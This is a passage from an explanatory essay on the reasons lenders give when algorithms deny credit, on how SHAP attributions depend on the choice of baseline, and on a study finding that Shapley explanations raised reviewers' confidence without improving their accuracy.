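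The rules leave some room for uncertainty. They don't require the lender to rank the reasons or state how much each one contributed, so the lender can name savings and checking account in a letter without deciding which ranked first. They also don't fix the number of reasons, though the official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the fourth and fifth features are nearly tied after a long run, the lender can list both.

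The harder problem is that the law doesn't define a principal reason precisely, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). The CFPB's interpretation accepts several methods. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose a simple scorecard adds up points for each factor:

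| Factor | Alice | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Credit history | 20 | 25 | 35 |

Alice's biggest shortfall compared with all applicants is in savings (20 points), but compared with those who just passed, it is in credit history (15 points). For an additive scorecard, these shortfalls equal the sizes of the SHAP attributions computed with each group as background. Both methods comply with the rule, and neither has sampling error. A lender could therefore choose between them after seeing the results, unless it had to pick one method in advance and use it for everyone.

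Importance ranges have little place in the notice itself, because the reasons must come from the system that made the decision.

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that it withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal didn't repeal the regulation or the official interpretation quoted above.

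### What reviewers do with explanations

Even a well-designed record is useful only if people can judge it well. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested Shapley explanations with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. They completed 3,735 reviews of cases from fraud, credit, income and maternal health data. For each case, participants saw a model's risk score and the applicant's or patient's data, decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

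Some cases had no explanation. The others came with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, which differed in how they filled in absent features. All eight used the same format, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with a short sentence about each. The researchers compared the results statistically, allowing for differences between participants and in case difficulty.

No kind of explanation reliably made people more accurate. The odds of a correct decision with an explanation were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without one, and none of the differences was significant. The study could still have missed a moderate benefit. For the best result, 1.19, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.81 to 1.74. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, the upper end of that interval would mean they were right 84% of the time with them.

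Three kinds of explanation clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher rating by a factor of 1.49 to 1.58. A fourth had a smaller effect, at 1.30, and the other four had no clear effect. The paper's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore too strong. Its warning about automation bias, or trusting a system too readily, is also based on confidence rising without a rise in accuracy. That is a good reason for concern, but a count of how often explanations led people to accept wrong scores would be stronger evidence.

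The low quality of the attributions makes the rise in confidence more worrying. The study used a neural network to produce them because a full SHAP calculation would have taken longer. For the two kinds of explanation that raised confidence most, the network's top feature matched that of a long SHAP run only 63% and 53% of the time on average. Nothing participants saw warned them about these mismatches.

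The experiment compared ways of defining an attribution and did not test intervals. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues mention that analysts can attach uncertainty estimates to Shapley values, but treat uncertainty as a property that doesn't differ between the eight kinds. The participants judged individual cases, whereas an auditor judges the model.

No experiment appears to compare auditors who see the uncertainty in attributions with auditors who don't. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers and found little empirical evidence on how uncertainty, communicated or not, affects trust, reliance or decisions. The experiments in the previous section don't fill this gap, because their participants were lay users who made decisions about wines, reviews or people instead of auditing models. To test auditors, researchers could build credit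 models, some of which rely on postcode, without telling auditors which, and give each auditor a single SHAP run, 20 runs or an interval. They could then count how often auditors flagged a model that ignored postcode or cleared one that used it.
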